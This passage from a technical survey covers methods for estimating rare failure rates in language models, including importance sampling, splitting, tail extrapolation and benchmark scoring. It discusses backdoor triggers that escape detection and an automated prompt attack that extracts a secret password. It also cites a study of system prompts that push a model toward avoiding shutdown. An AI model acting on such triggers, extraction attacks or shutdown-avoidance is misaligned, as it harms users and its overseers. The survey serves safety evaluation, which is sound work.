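Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling for this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They draw responses from a version of the original model that is more likely to give harmful answers, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. The identity and its dangers are the same as before, and the second model must still be able to produce every harmful response the original can. Their repeated sampling also shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it always chose its top-scoring token,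 but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when it sampled 10,000 responses to each.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to splitting. The algorithm generates many responses to one prompt in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished responses into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of responses, whatever the group's probability. To do this, it picks responses within the group to copy at random, with probability proportional to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

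Suppose 100 partial responses start with a weight of 0.01 each, and at the first pause two of them look promising. The method replaces those two with 50 copies, which split their total weight of 0.02 and so have a weight of 0.0004 each. It reduces the other 98 responses to 50, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If ten of the promising copies end in the rare event and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004. The original model still generates every word, and the method changes only how many copies of each partial response continue.

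Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under any grouping, even a random one. But for an event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the estimate was zero in 91% of runs with random grouping, compared with 3% with the most reliable grouping they list. That grouping used the model's internal activations early in the response and a toxicity score later, when there was enough text for the score to be informative.

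If someone later widens the definition of the event, the old samples from their method still give an unbiased estimate, because they came from the original model. An ideal proposal for the narrow event would never have produced the newly included responses. For example, a tester who had used such a proposal for harmful disagreements could not reuse the samples to get an unbiased estimate for disagreements of any kind.

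| Method | What it samples | What the probability averages over |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Strings of tokens | Inputs from D |
| Webb and colleagues | Altered versions of an input | Inputs from a chosen distribution |
| GA-AMLS | Activations | Inputs from D, through a fitted distribution |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses from a second model | Sampled responses to one prompt |
| Weighted ensemble | Partial responses from the original model | Sampled responses to one prompt |

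A disagreement rate based on top-scoring answers is an average over inputs, so the methods in the last two rows do not estimate it as they stand. They could if D were a language model that writes the inputs. The unfinished texts would then be partial inputs, and the event would be a disagreement between the network and the program on the finished input. Neither group of researchers tried this.

### Triggers that give no gradual signal

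Every method in the table needs a signal that changes as samples get closer to disagreement. In the example with 20 random bits, suppose each additional 1 raises the margin a little. ITGIS then learns to sample 1s more often, and splitting collects strings with 14 of them, then 16, then 18.

In the earlier example, a single trigger among all strings of 30 random bits has a probability of about one in a billion. Suppose the margin is about −5 on every other string, including those that differ from the trigger in only one bit. The gradients then carry no information about the trigger, so ITGIS and MHIS either sample from a distribution no better than D or follow small variations in the margin unrelated to the trigger. With 65,536 draws from D, the chance of finding the trigger is about 0.006%, and if no draw finds it, the estimate is zero.

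Splitting does no better. If the other margins vary slightly, the particles move towards the inputs with the highest margins, which may be far from the trigger. The product of the factors shrinks until it falls below the cut-off, and the algorithm returns zero. If the margins are exactly equal, every particle survives every round, the product stays at 1 and the algorithm never reaches the cut-off. A move that changes one bit can reach the trigger only from one of its 30 neighbours, and nothing steers particles towards those neighbours.

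A score based on the network's inner activations might help, since some part of the network must detect the trigger. An inner unit may respond to half of the trigger before the output scores change, much as activations gave Liu and colleagues an earlier signal than their toxicity score did. But the tester would have to guess which unit to watch without having seen the trigger. If the tester can only run the classifier, no score will help against the signature triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues.

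Wu and Hilton conclude that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an example of the event, but that estimating the event's probability is sometimes easier. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that hash's probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

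## Extrapolating from margins and activations that were observed

Some methods estimate a disagreement rate without finding any disagreements. The tester runs the network and the program on inputs sampled from D, records how close each input came to a disagreement, fits a curve to those measurements and uses it to calculate the probability of a disagreement. The estimate can be far smaller than one over the number of inputs sampled. It is accurate only if the curve still fits beyond the most extreme measurement, which the tester cannot check from the sample.

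### A normal curve fitted to the margin

The simplest choice is to fit a normal curve to the margins. If they have mean μ, which is negative, and standard deviation σ, the estimated disagreement rate is the area under the curve to the right of zero. Wu and Hilton's version for a fixed target token, which they treat as a simple baseline, is called Gaussian Logit Difference ("logit" is another word for a network's score). It fits the curve to the target's score minus the highest score. They replace the area with a similar formula, exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c, and choose its four constants to give the best results on tokens whose probabilities they already know. A tester with a new network and program has no known rates to fit the constants to, so only the plain area is available.

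Suppose 1,000 test inputs have margins with mean −6 and standard deviation 1, and none is above zero. The table compares three curves with that mean and standard deviation. A Student-t curve has heavier tails when a setting called the degrees of freedom is lower.

| Curve | Estimated disagreement rate | Chance that 1,000 tests find none |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 100% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 97% |
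| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 75% |

The highest estimate is about 290,000 times the lowest, yet under all three curves a test would probably find no disagreements. A histogram of the margins may rule out some curves, but only by their shape within the observed range. Without an assumption about shape, a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1 imply only that d is at most 1/(1 + 6²), or 2.7%, even if both figures are exact.

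There is some evidence that normal curves have tails that are too thin for language models. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method, using normal curves for the activations instead of Student-t curves made the median loss about five times as high.

### Fitting only the largest margins

Ordinary inputs largely determine the mean and standard deviation, although the inputs closest to disagreement say more about the tail. Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to predict floods and heavy rainfall, discards the ordinary values and fits a curve to the largest ones. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, describe the usual form. Pick a high threshold u. Under mild conditions, the amount by which values exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution of the values as a whole:

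P(margin > u + x, given margin > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ).

Here s sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/s), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a finite value. For a threshold below zero, setting x = |u| gives the disagreement rate:

d ≈ (share of margins above u) × (1 + ξ|u|/s)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 margins are above −4 and the fitted scale is 0.4. The estimate then depends on ξ:

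| ξ | Estimated disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

If 100 values exceed the threshold and the true ξ is near zero, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.1, so a tester who estimated ξ as zero could not rule out any row of the table.

The zero in the first row is particularly dangerous because it can appear even when the margins are exactly normal. The tail of a normal curve has ξ = 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison note that it approaches this limit so slowly that fits to normal data give a negative ξ in practice. For margins with mean −6 and standard deviation 1, the generalized Pareto curve that matches the normal curve at its top 1% has ξ ≈ −0.13 and stops at about −0.7, so the estimated disagreement rate would be zero, although the true rate is about 10⁻⁹.

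The choice of threshold matters too. A high threshold leaves few values to fit, and a low one lets ordinary values influence the estimated shape of the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing it and apply most of them to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padua. Among the methods that fit the generalized Pareto curve directly, the thresholds ranged from 13.6 to 53.1 mm and the estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimated 100-year rainfall varied only from 108 to 125 mm, but the record covers 139 summers, so estimating it hardly counts as extrapolation. The differences are larger further out. The probability of more than 200 mm on a wet summer day, calculated here from the published figures, is about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the fit with the lowest ξ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the fit with the highest.

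According to *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023), relying on a single threshold misstates the uncertainty of the result. A tester who extrapolates margins should at least repeat the fit at several thresholds and report the whole range of estimates.

### A test on language models

The main test of extreme-value extrapolation on language models is by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's response shows a certain behaviour, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then assumed that, among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a log scale:

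log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This is the exponential tail, with ξ = 0. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation set and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. The only reason they give for expecting this shape is an informal analogy with how regularly a language model's loss falls as training continues.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the evaluation set. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

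| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the larger set of queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a cut-off | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row is the closest to a disagreement rate, since it concerns how often a score crosses a fixed threshold. In that row, the top-ten method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven and the normal curve by a factor of thousands. The normal curve did worse with larger evaluation sets, perhaps because Jones and colleagues forecast only events too rare to be expected in the evaluation set, so a larger set meant forecasting rarer events.

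In another of their experiments, the model answered questions with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The inputs were system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. A system prompt counted as a failure if it raised the probability of the misaligned option above 0.5, which makes that option the model's top answer. The failure rate is therefore the rate at which the model disagrees with a trivial program that always picks the other option. Jones and colleagues made forecasts only from evaluation sets with no failures. The average error was 1.05 powers of ten for the line and 4.10 for the normal curve.

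An average error of about a factor of ten is good for an event that never appeared in the sample, but the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets and came from the same distribution. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ from 1,000 inputs would require the line to stay straight for three powers of ten beyond that range.

Much of the work on dangerous topics also used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful response. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response in any wording. They found that they could use 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to reliably forecast the worst cases in the other 70%. This was a much easier test, because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and nearly every original query had rewordings in both.

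### Choosing a scale for the line

The method also works unchanged when the extracted program's answer varies from input to input. The tester can fit the line to the largest margins, and the line's value b at a margin of zero gives the estimate d = e^b. However, a line that is straight in the margin is curved in ψ, and the choice between the margin and ψ can matter more than the fit.

Suppose a network has two possible answers, and one margin in 100 is above −10 and one in 1,000 is above −8. With the rate on a log scale, a straight line through these two points reaches a margin of zero at a rate of 10⁻⁷. Converting each margin to the probability of the answer the program did not give, 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), and then to ψ before drawing the line gives a rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. Both lines fit the two points exactly, so the points can't show which scale is right. The results of Jones and colleagues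 support ψ for the behaviours they measured, but they didn't test either scale on margins between a network and an extracted program.

### Why forecasts came out too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the errors in these forecasts come from. Random variation in the highest scores tends to make forecasts from a line through ten points too high, which may be why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest p were too low. Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The forecast will also be too low if the larger set contains a rare kind of input that the sample lacks.

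On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. The score was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. In an example chosen to show a large error, a line through the top 50 of 250 prompts gave a forecast about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

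The number of points in the fit plays the same role as the threshold in the rainfall example. When the score was the length of the response, the average error changed from positive to negative at around 80 points. When the score measured how unpredictable the response's words are, the average error stayed positive and was about six times as large with 500 points as with ten, so no number of points would have suited both scores.

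Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until the line forecasts its worst cases well. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. But fine-tuning produces a different network, so anyone who had already extracted a program would have to repeat the extraction.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

A margin reduces everything the network computes to one number. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) instead uses the network's last activation vector, which in their models has 512 numbers. For a fixed target token, it works as follows:

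1. Run the network on n inputs and record the vectors.
2. Whiten them: subtract the mean and apply a linear transformation, so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the point closest to the mean at which the target has the highest score, and take the direction from the mean to that point.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a along this direction and a part b containing everything else.
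5. Combine every a with every b, which turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones.
6. Return the share of synthetic vectors for which the target has the highest score.

With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but they don't have to be built. For each b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the algorithm can sort the a's once and look up how many fall inside.

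As a simplified example of how recombination helps, let a and b be independent standard normal variables, and let the event be a + b > 6, which has probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains 0.011 such cases on average. Pairing every a with every b gives a million combinations, which contain about 11, because a large a from one input can be paired with a large b from another. If the event depended only on a, recombination would not help, because it creates no new values of a. Wu and Hilton calculate how the number of samples needed depends on how much each part matters. For normal parts and an event of probability 10⁻⁹, it is roughly 32,000 if both matter equally, 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one matters.

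QLD treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose each part takes a large value on one input in 1,000, equally often positive and negative, and the event requires both to be large and positive. Recombination gives an estimate of (1/2,000)², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the large values always occur on different inputs, the parts are uncorrelated but the event never happens, so the estimate is too high. If they always occur on the same inputs, with independent signs, the parts are still uncorrelated but the true rate is 1/4,000, a thousand times the estimate.

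Parulekar and Liu found that, in practice, QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. They attribute this to activations with heavy tails and a few dominant coordinates, which can persist after whitening. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off before matching that of importance sampling. They take this as a sign that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

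### Adapting QLD to disagreement

QLD needs a fixed target, so the tester groups the inputs by the program's answer t, as for GA-AMLS, and adds up P(g(x) = t) · P(f(x) ≠ t, given g(x) = t) over all answers. The tester gets the first factor by counting how often the program gives each answer. For the second, the tester whitens, splits and recombines the activations within each group, and counts the synthetic vectors for which the network's top answer is not t. The sorting shortcut still works, because for each b the values of a that make t the network's top answer form one interval, and all values outside it are disagreements. Suppose the program accepts 90% of inputs and rejects 10%, and QLD estimates disagreement at 10⁻⁸ among the accepted inputs and 4 × 10⁻⁷ among the rejected ones. Then d is 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁸.

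A single direction per group may not be enough when there are many possible answers, because rivals to t can lie in different directions from the mean. The tester can then estimate P(f(x) = r, given g(x) = t) separately for each rival r and add the results. Each estimate has a fixed target, which is the kind of problem QLD was designed for. For a network that chooses between "a", "b" and an end marker, the tester needs six estimates, all made from the same recorded activations.

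Rare answers are harder to handle. If the program gives some answer on one input in 1,000, a sample of 65,536 contains only about 66 cases, too few to whiten vectors of 512 numbers. Short extracted programs take little computing time, so the tester can run the program on many more inputs and run the network only on those where the program gives the rare answer.

This adaptation is a derivation, not a reported experiment, so it is unknown whether QLD also overestimates disagreement with an extracted program.

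### Triggers with a separate mechanism

All these methods assume that the rare disagreements are extreme cases of the same variation that appears in ordinary margins or activations. The assumption fails when a trigger causes disagreements through a separate mechanism. Suppose the margins on ordinary inputs are normal with mean −6 and standard deviation 1, but one input in ten million contains a trigger that makes the network contradict the program. The disagreement rate is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. A sample of a million inputs has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If it contains none, its margins have the same distribution as those of a network without the trigger, whose disagreement rate is 10⁻⁹, so no calculation from these margins can distinguish the two networks. A perfectly fitted normal curve gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for both.

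A more flexible curve is no better. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a generalized Pareto fit contains no information about a rare kind of input missing from the sample. They built such a case by telling a language model to keep a password secret and testing it with prompts designed to extract the password. An automated attack had optimized 0.32% of the prompts against that model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, but a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Adjusting the forecasts with a correction learned from other passwords reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six, while fine-tuning the model reduced it by a factor of about 60.

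The confidence interval from a fitted curve assumes that the curve has the right shape and covers only the uncertainty in its parameters. It is therefore not an upper confidence bound on d like the one from the rule of three, which holds whatever causes the disagreements. The curve may be especially likely to have the wrong shape for extracted programs, because the connections that pruning removes have almost no effect on ordinary margins.

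QLD can sometimes detect a trigger that no sampled input contains. Suppose the trigger consists of two independent features, each present in one input in 10,000, and each moves the final activations part of the way towards changing the network's answer. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains six or seven examples of each feature but almost certainly no input with both. If one feature appears in part a and the other in part b, recombination brings them together about 43 times among the 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, which gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁸. But if an earlier layer passes on a signal only when both features are present, the final activations for the sampled inputs contain no sign of either feature, and QLD misses the trigger.

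## How the estimators perform when the true rate is known

An estimator can give a steady, plausible figure that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Researchers can check for this directly by running it on a case where the true rate is known. They pick an event just common enough to measure by brute force, count how often it occurs over billions of runs, and then allow the estimator so few runs that ordinary sampling would usually find nothing.

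### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton built the test that later work on language models has reused. Their event is a chosen token getting the highest score of any next token. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions:

- random hexadecimal characters
- capitalized names from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
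- capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:"
- English words
- Spanish words
- a prompt built on the pattern "A for American, R for Return"

Each distribution produces strings of a fixed length, between 21 and 34 tokens.

Wu and Hilton ran each network on 2³² strings (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token ranked first. For nearly every combination of network and distribution, they randomly picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs to estimate each probability. That many ordinary samples have less than a 1% chance of containing a case when the probability is 10⁻⁷, and almost a 50% chance when it is 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalized them before testing the other four, where the results were similar.

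### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

The squared difference between the estimate and the true probability is a poor score when probabilities are this small, because it doesn't show how large the error is relative to the true value. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the estimate is a thousand times too high and the squared error is about 10⁻¹². If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the estimate is only 10% too high, but the squared error is also about 10⁻¹².

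Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. If p is 10⁻⁸ and the estimate is 10⁻⁹, the ratio of p to the estimate is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. If the estimate is 10⁻⁷, the ratio is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate ten times too low therefore has almost five times the loss of one ten times too high.

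The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting the expected value of the probability. If the evidence leaves 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ equally likely, the best estimate under this loss is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is also the right figure for predicting how many cases a deployment will produce. The squared error of the logarithm, another common score, is lowest on average at 10⁻⁸, which is five times too low for that purpose.

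### Importance sampling came first

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last row shows the lowest possible loss from giving the same answer for every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
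| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average. The normal curve fitted to score differences did barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the one-layer network and MHIS on the four-layer one. Wu and Hilton think this is because ITGIS's linear approximation fits larger networks less well.

Losses vary a good deal around these averages. On the four-layer network, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the "A for American" prompts, and ITGIS had 2.30. On Spanish words, ITGIS had 1.66 and MHIS 2.19, with QLD between them. Across the 24 combinations of network and distribution, MHIS had the lowest loss in twelve, ITGIS in eleven and QLD in one. A tester with a new network and program could not reliably tell in advance which sampler to trust.

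Wu and Hilton also report squared errors of the logarithm, which are easier to interpret. On the four-layer network, the root-mean-square error was a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the best constant. MHIS therefore improved on the best constant, but when it gave an estimate of 10⁻⁷, the true rate could easily be 2 × 10⁻⁸ or 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This setting is narrow. Its input positions are all independent, which isn't true of some tasks from which Huang and colleagues extracted programs, such as copying a string without repeated symbols. A filter could also easily block a single bad token, as Wu and Hilton point out, whereas the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's own summary of the work, adds that QLD and the normal curve would run unchanged on other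 input distributions because they need only samples. It also says that more advanced samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, so the table ranks fairly simple versions of each approach.

### A correction that needed the true answers

The importance samplers often found no case of the event and returned zero. The Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate, so a single zero would make a method's average loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it, which turns a zero into the small positive number b. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and distribution, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

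Fitting these constants requires the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that these are unknown in real applications, where the goal is to estimate them. The correction also hides consistent bias. A method whose estimates were always exactly a hundred times too high would get a perfect score, because setting a = 0.01 would correct them all. The losses in the table therefore measure how accurate a method's estimates are after calibration, and the raw estimates can be much worse.

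### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu's replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, stays finite at zero without changing the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

loss = p^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral adds up a cost over the distance between the truth and the estimate. Because (t + ε)^(−α) grows as t approaches zero, moving towards zero can cost more than moving away from it. The three constants have separate jobs:

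- α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At 1.5, being ten times too high costs the same as being ten times too low, and above 1.5 the underestimate costs more.
- γ gives rarer events extra weight in the average. At zero, a tenfold error counts about the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵.
- ε is a tiny shift that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

When ε and γ are zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 0 gives squared error multiplied by a factor that depends on p.

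For a true probability of 10⁻⁸ and α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 100 at α = 1.5 and about 30,000 at α = 2. The choice of ε therefore largely determines the scores of methods that often return zero, and Parulekar and Liu confirm that the importance samplers' losses fall steeply as ε grows.

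### Two reversals of the ranking

Parulekar and Liu used the same networks, distributions and reference counts to compare the earlier methods with their GA-AMLS, which applies splitting to activations. The table gives average losses with γ = 0.

| α | Network | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
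| 1.5 | 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

MHIS and ITGIS came first in Wu and Hilton's ranking but come last here, mainly because their zero estimates now count as zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

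The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS also reverses depending on how errors are penalised. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, GA-AMLS is clearly better on two networks and nearly tied with QLD on the third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD is better on all three because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS estimates are centred closer to the true rate but are more spread out, and some are far too low.

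The raw errors are large for every method. If all estimates were wrong by the same factor, an average loss of 17 at α = 1.5 would correspond to a factor of about 110, and a loss of 47 to about 650. Repeating the estimate doesn't expose these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 tokens, the five results for a token typically differed by no more than about a quarter, although the errors on different tokens varied by a factor of anywhere from four to over a thousand.

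Some of the worst underestimates come from the curve that GA-AMLS fits to the activations. On 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the default Student-t curve, compared with 92% with a normal curve. Switching curves made little difference on English words or on Python tokens ending with a colon, so testing on those inputs alone would not have shown how much the choice matters.

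The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS had its largest advantage on rare tokens. For tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times (probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁸), its loss was 12 to 21 on the three networks, compared with 45 to 73 for QLD. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger networks.

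The methods also had unequal budgets. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and used 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations.

### Which errors matter for a safety claim

If an estimate of the disagreement rate is too low, people may rely on an extracted program that disagrees with the network too often. If it is too high, they do extra testing or reject a good program. Underestimating is usually worse, so α should be above 1.5 for a safety claim. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 1.7 to 2.2 for routine product oversight and from 3 to 6 for a catastrophic-risk audit.

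High values of α reward estimates that are safe but useless. At α = 4, a method that always answers "probability 1" has a loss of at most 1/6 per event, the same loss as an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.5. Even at α = 2, that method would lose only 10 to 20 per event on this benchmark. Its average loss would be lower than GA-AMLS's on all three networks and QLD's on two of them, because a few severe underestimates dominate the averages for GA-AMLS and QLD. A value near 2 is reasonable for a safety claim if the tester also reports how far the overestimates exceed the true rate.

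If the claim is that d is below 10⁻⁷, the tester learns more by choosing known events with probabilities near 10⁻⁷ than by raising γ. Raising γ gives the most weight to the rarest events, whose reference probabilities are the least certain.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common score, relative squared error, can penalise overestimates far more than underestimates. The score is (q/p − 1)², where q is the estimate and p is the true rate. It is 81 for an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 for one a hundred times too high, but it never exceeds 1 for an underestimate. A method that always returned zero would score 1 and beat one that was regularly ten times too high. Yang and colleagues instead report how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the true rate in 95% of repeated runs.

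That figure can serve as a safety factor. If 95% of a method's estimates for events with known rates were at least a hundredth of the true rate, multiplying a new estimate by 100 gives a cautious estimate. This is reliable only if the new event resembles the ones in the test.

### Finding the true rate without counting

When the reference rate comes from brute-force sampling, an estimator can be tested only on events common enough to appear in that sample. Angell and colleagues checked their importance sampler against 10,000 ordinary responses to each harmful request. With 1,000 samples, the importance sampler gave nearly the same estimate on most requests, but 10,000 responses are too few to confirm a probability far below 10⁻⁴. Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% standard error would take about 10¹¹ runs.

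Yang and colleagues compute their reference values without counting how often an event occurs. One of their events is that a particular token appears in a sampled response. At every step, the model assigns that token a probability, whether or not it is drawn. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every response, including those without the token. The reference values have standard errors of about 1%, even for the rarest events.

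One study used known event rates to test a method that adjusts a model's weights until it produces the event often, then reweights the results as in importance sampling. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error of estimates from 128 responses averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 16. Training the adjusted model took further runs.

This shortcut works for sampled outputs because each response has a probability between 0 and 1. It has no direct equivalent for top-scoring answers, where the network and the program either agree or disagree on each input. Testing the estimators on a network and an extracted program therefore requires another source of known rates.

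### Known rates for a network and a program

One way to find the true disagreement rate d is to enumerate every input of a small task. A small network can process all of the roughly 2.1 billion binary strings of length 1 to 30 in a day or less. The tester records every disagreement, then adds up their probabilities under any reference distribution over those strings to get d exactly, without running the network again. The tester then allows the estimator 65,536 runs and no access to the list of disagreements.

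A pair that disagrees on several percent of inputs, as many of Huang and colleagues' pairs do, can still be used to test estimators on rare events. The tester raises the margin an input must reach to be counted from zero to a higher level, for example by counting only inputs on which the network scores another answer at least 5 higher than the program's. Raising the level makes the event rarer, and the full list gives its exact probability at every level. These events come from the network's own behaviour, although only on short strings.

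The other option is to plant disagreements. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the tester reverses the program's answer on a set S of inputs with known probability s. Agreements inside S become disagreements, and the reverse. The new disagreement rate is

d′ = d + s − 2 · P(x in S and f(x) ≠ g(x)).

If the original disagreement rate d is smaller than the probability s of the planted set, the rate after planting lies between s − d and s + d. For example, three billion tests without a disagreement bound d at 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. Planting a set of probability 10⁻⁷ then gives a rate that the tester knows to within about 1%, at the same confidence. When d is 5%, a planted set that small has almost no effect on the rate.

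Compiled networks avoid this problem because they start from a program instead of training data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs into transformers and lists two existing collections, one of 121 programs and one of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. If the compilation is exact, d is zero and d′ equals s. But these transformers use only hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them gradually, so their margins may behave differently from a trained network's. The paper also describes translating them into transformers whose weights are distributed like a trained network's, which would make a more realistic test.

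None of the rare-event studies described so far ran either test on an extracted program. The closest experiment concerns ordinary software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) tests a tool called DiSE, which combines sampling with a logic solver that determines the result for whole regions of the input space. In one benchmark, the failure rate is known by construction and varies over four powers of ten. For rates between 0.0005 and 0.002, DiSE needed a roughly constant number of samples to estimate the rate to within 0.005. That margin is larger than the rates, so the result doesn't show that DiSE can distinguish such a rate from zero. Above a rate of about 0.01, plain sampling was more efficient.

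### Planted and natural disagreements

An estimator's success on planted disagreements depends heavily on how the tester plants them. Suppose D draws strings of 31 bits, each a 1 with probability 0.9, and both the network and the program answer 1 when at least 16 bits are 1s. The tester tries two edits to the program:

| Edit to the program | Disagreement rate | Signal in the margin |
|---|---|---|
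| Require at least 17 ones instead of 16 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | Probably rises steadily as the number of 1s falls towards 16 |
| Reverse the answer on seven particular strings, each with seven 0s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | Nothing distinguishes the neighbours of these strings from similar ones |

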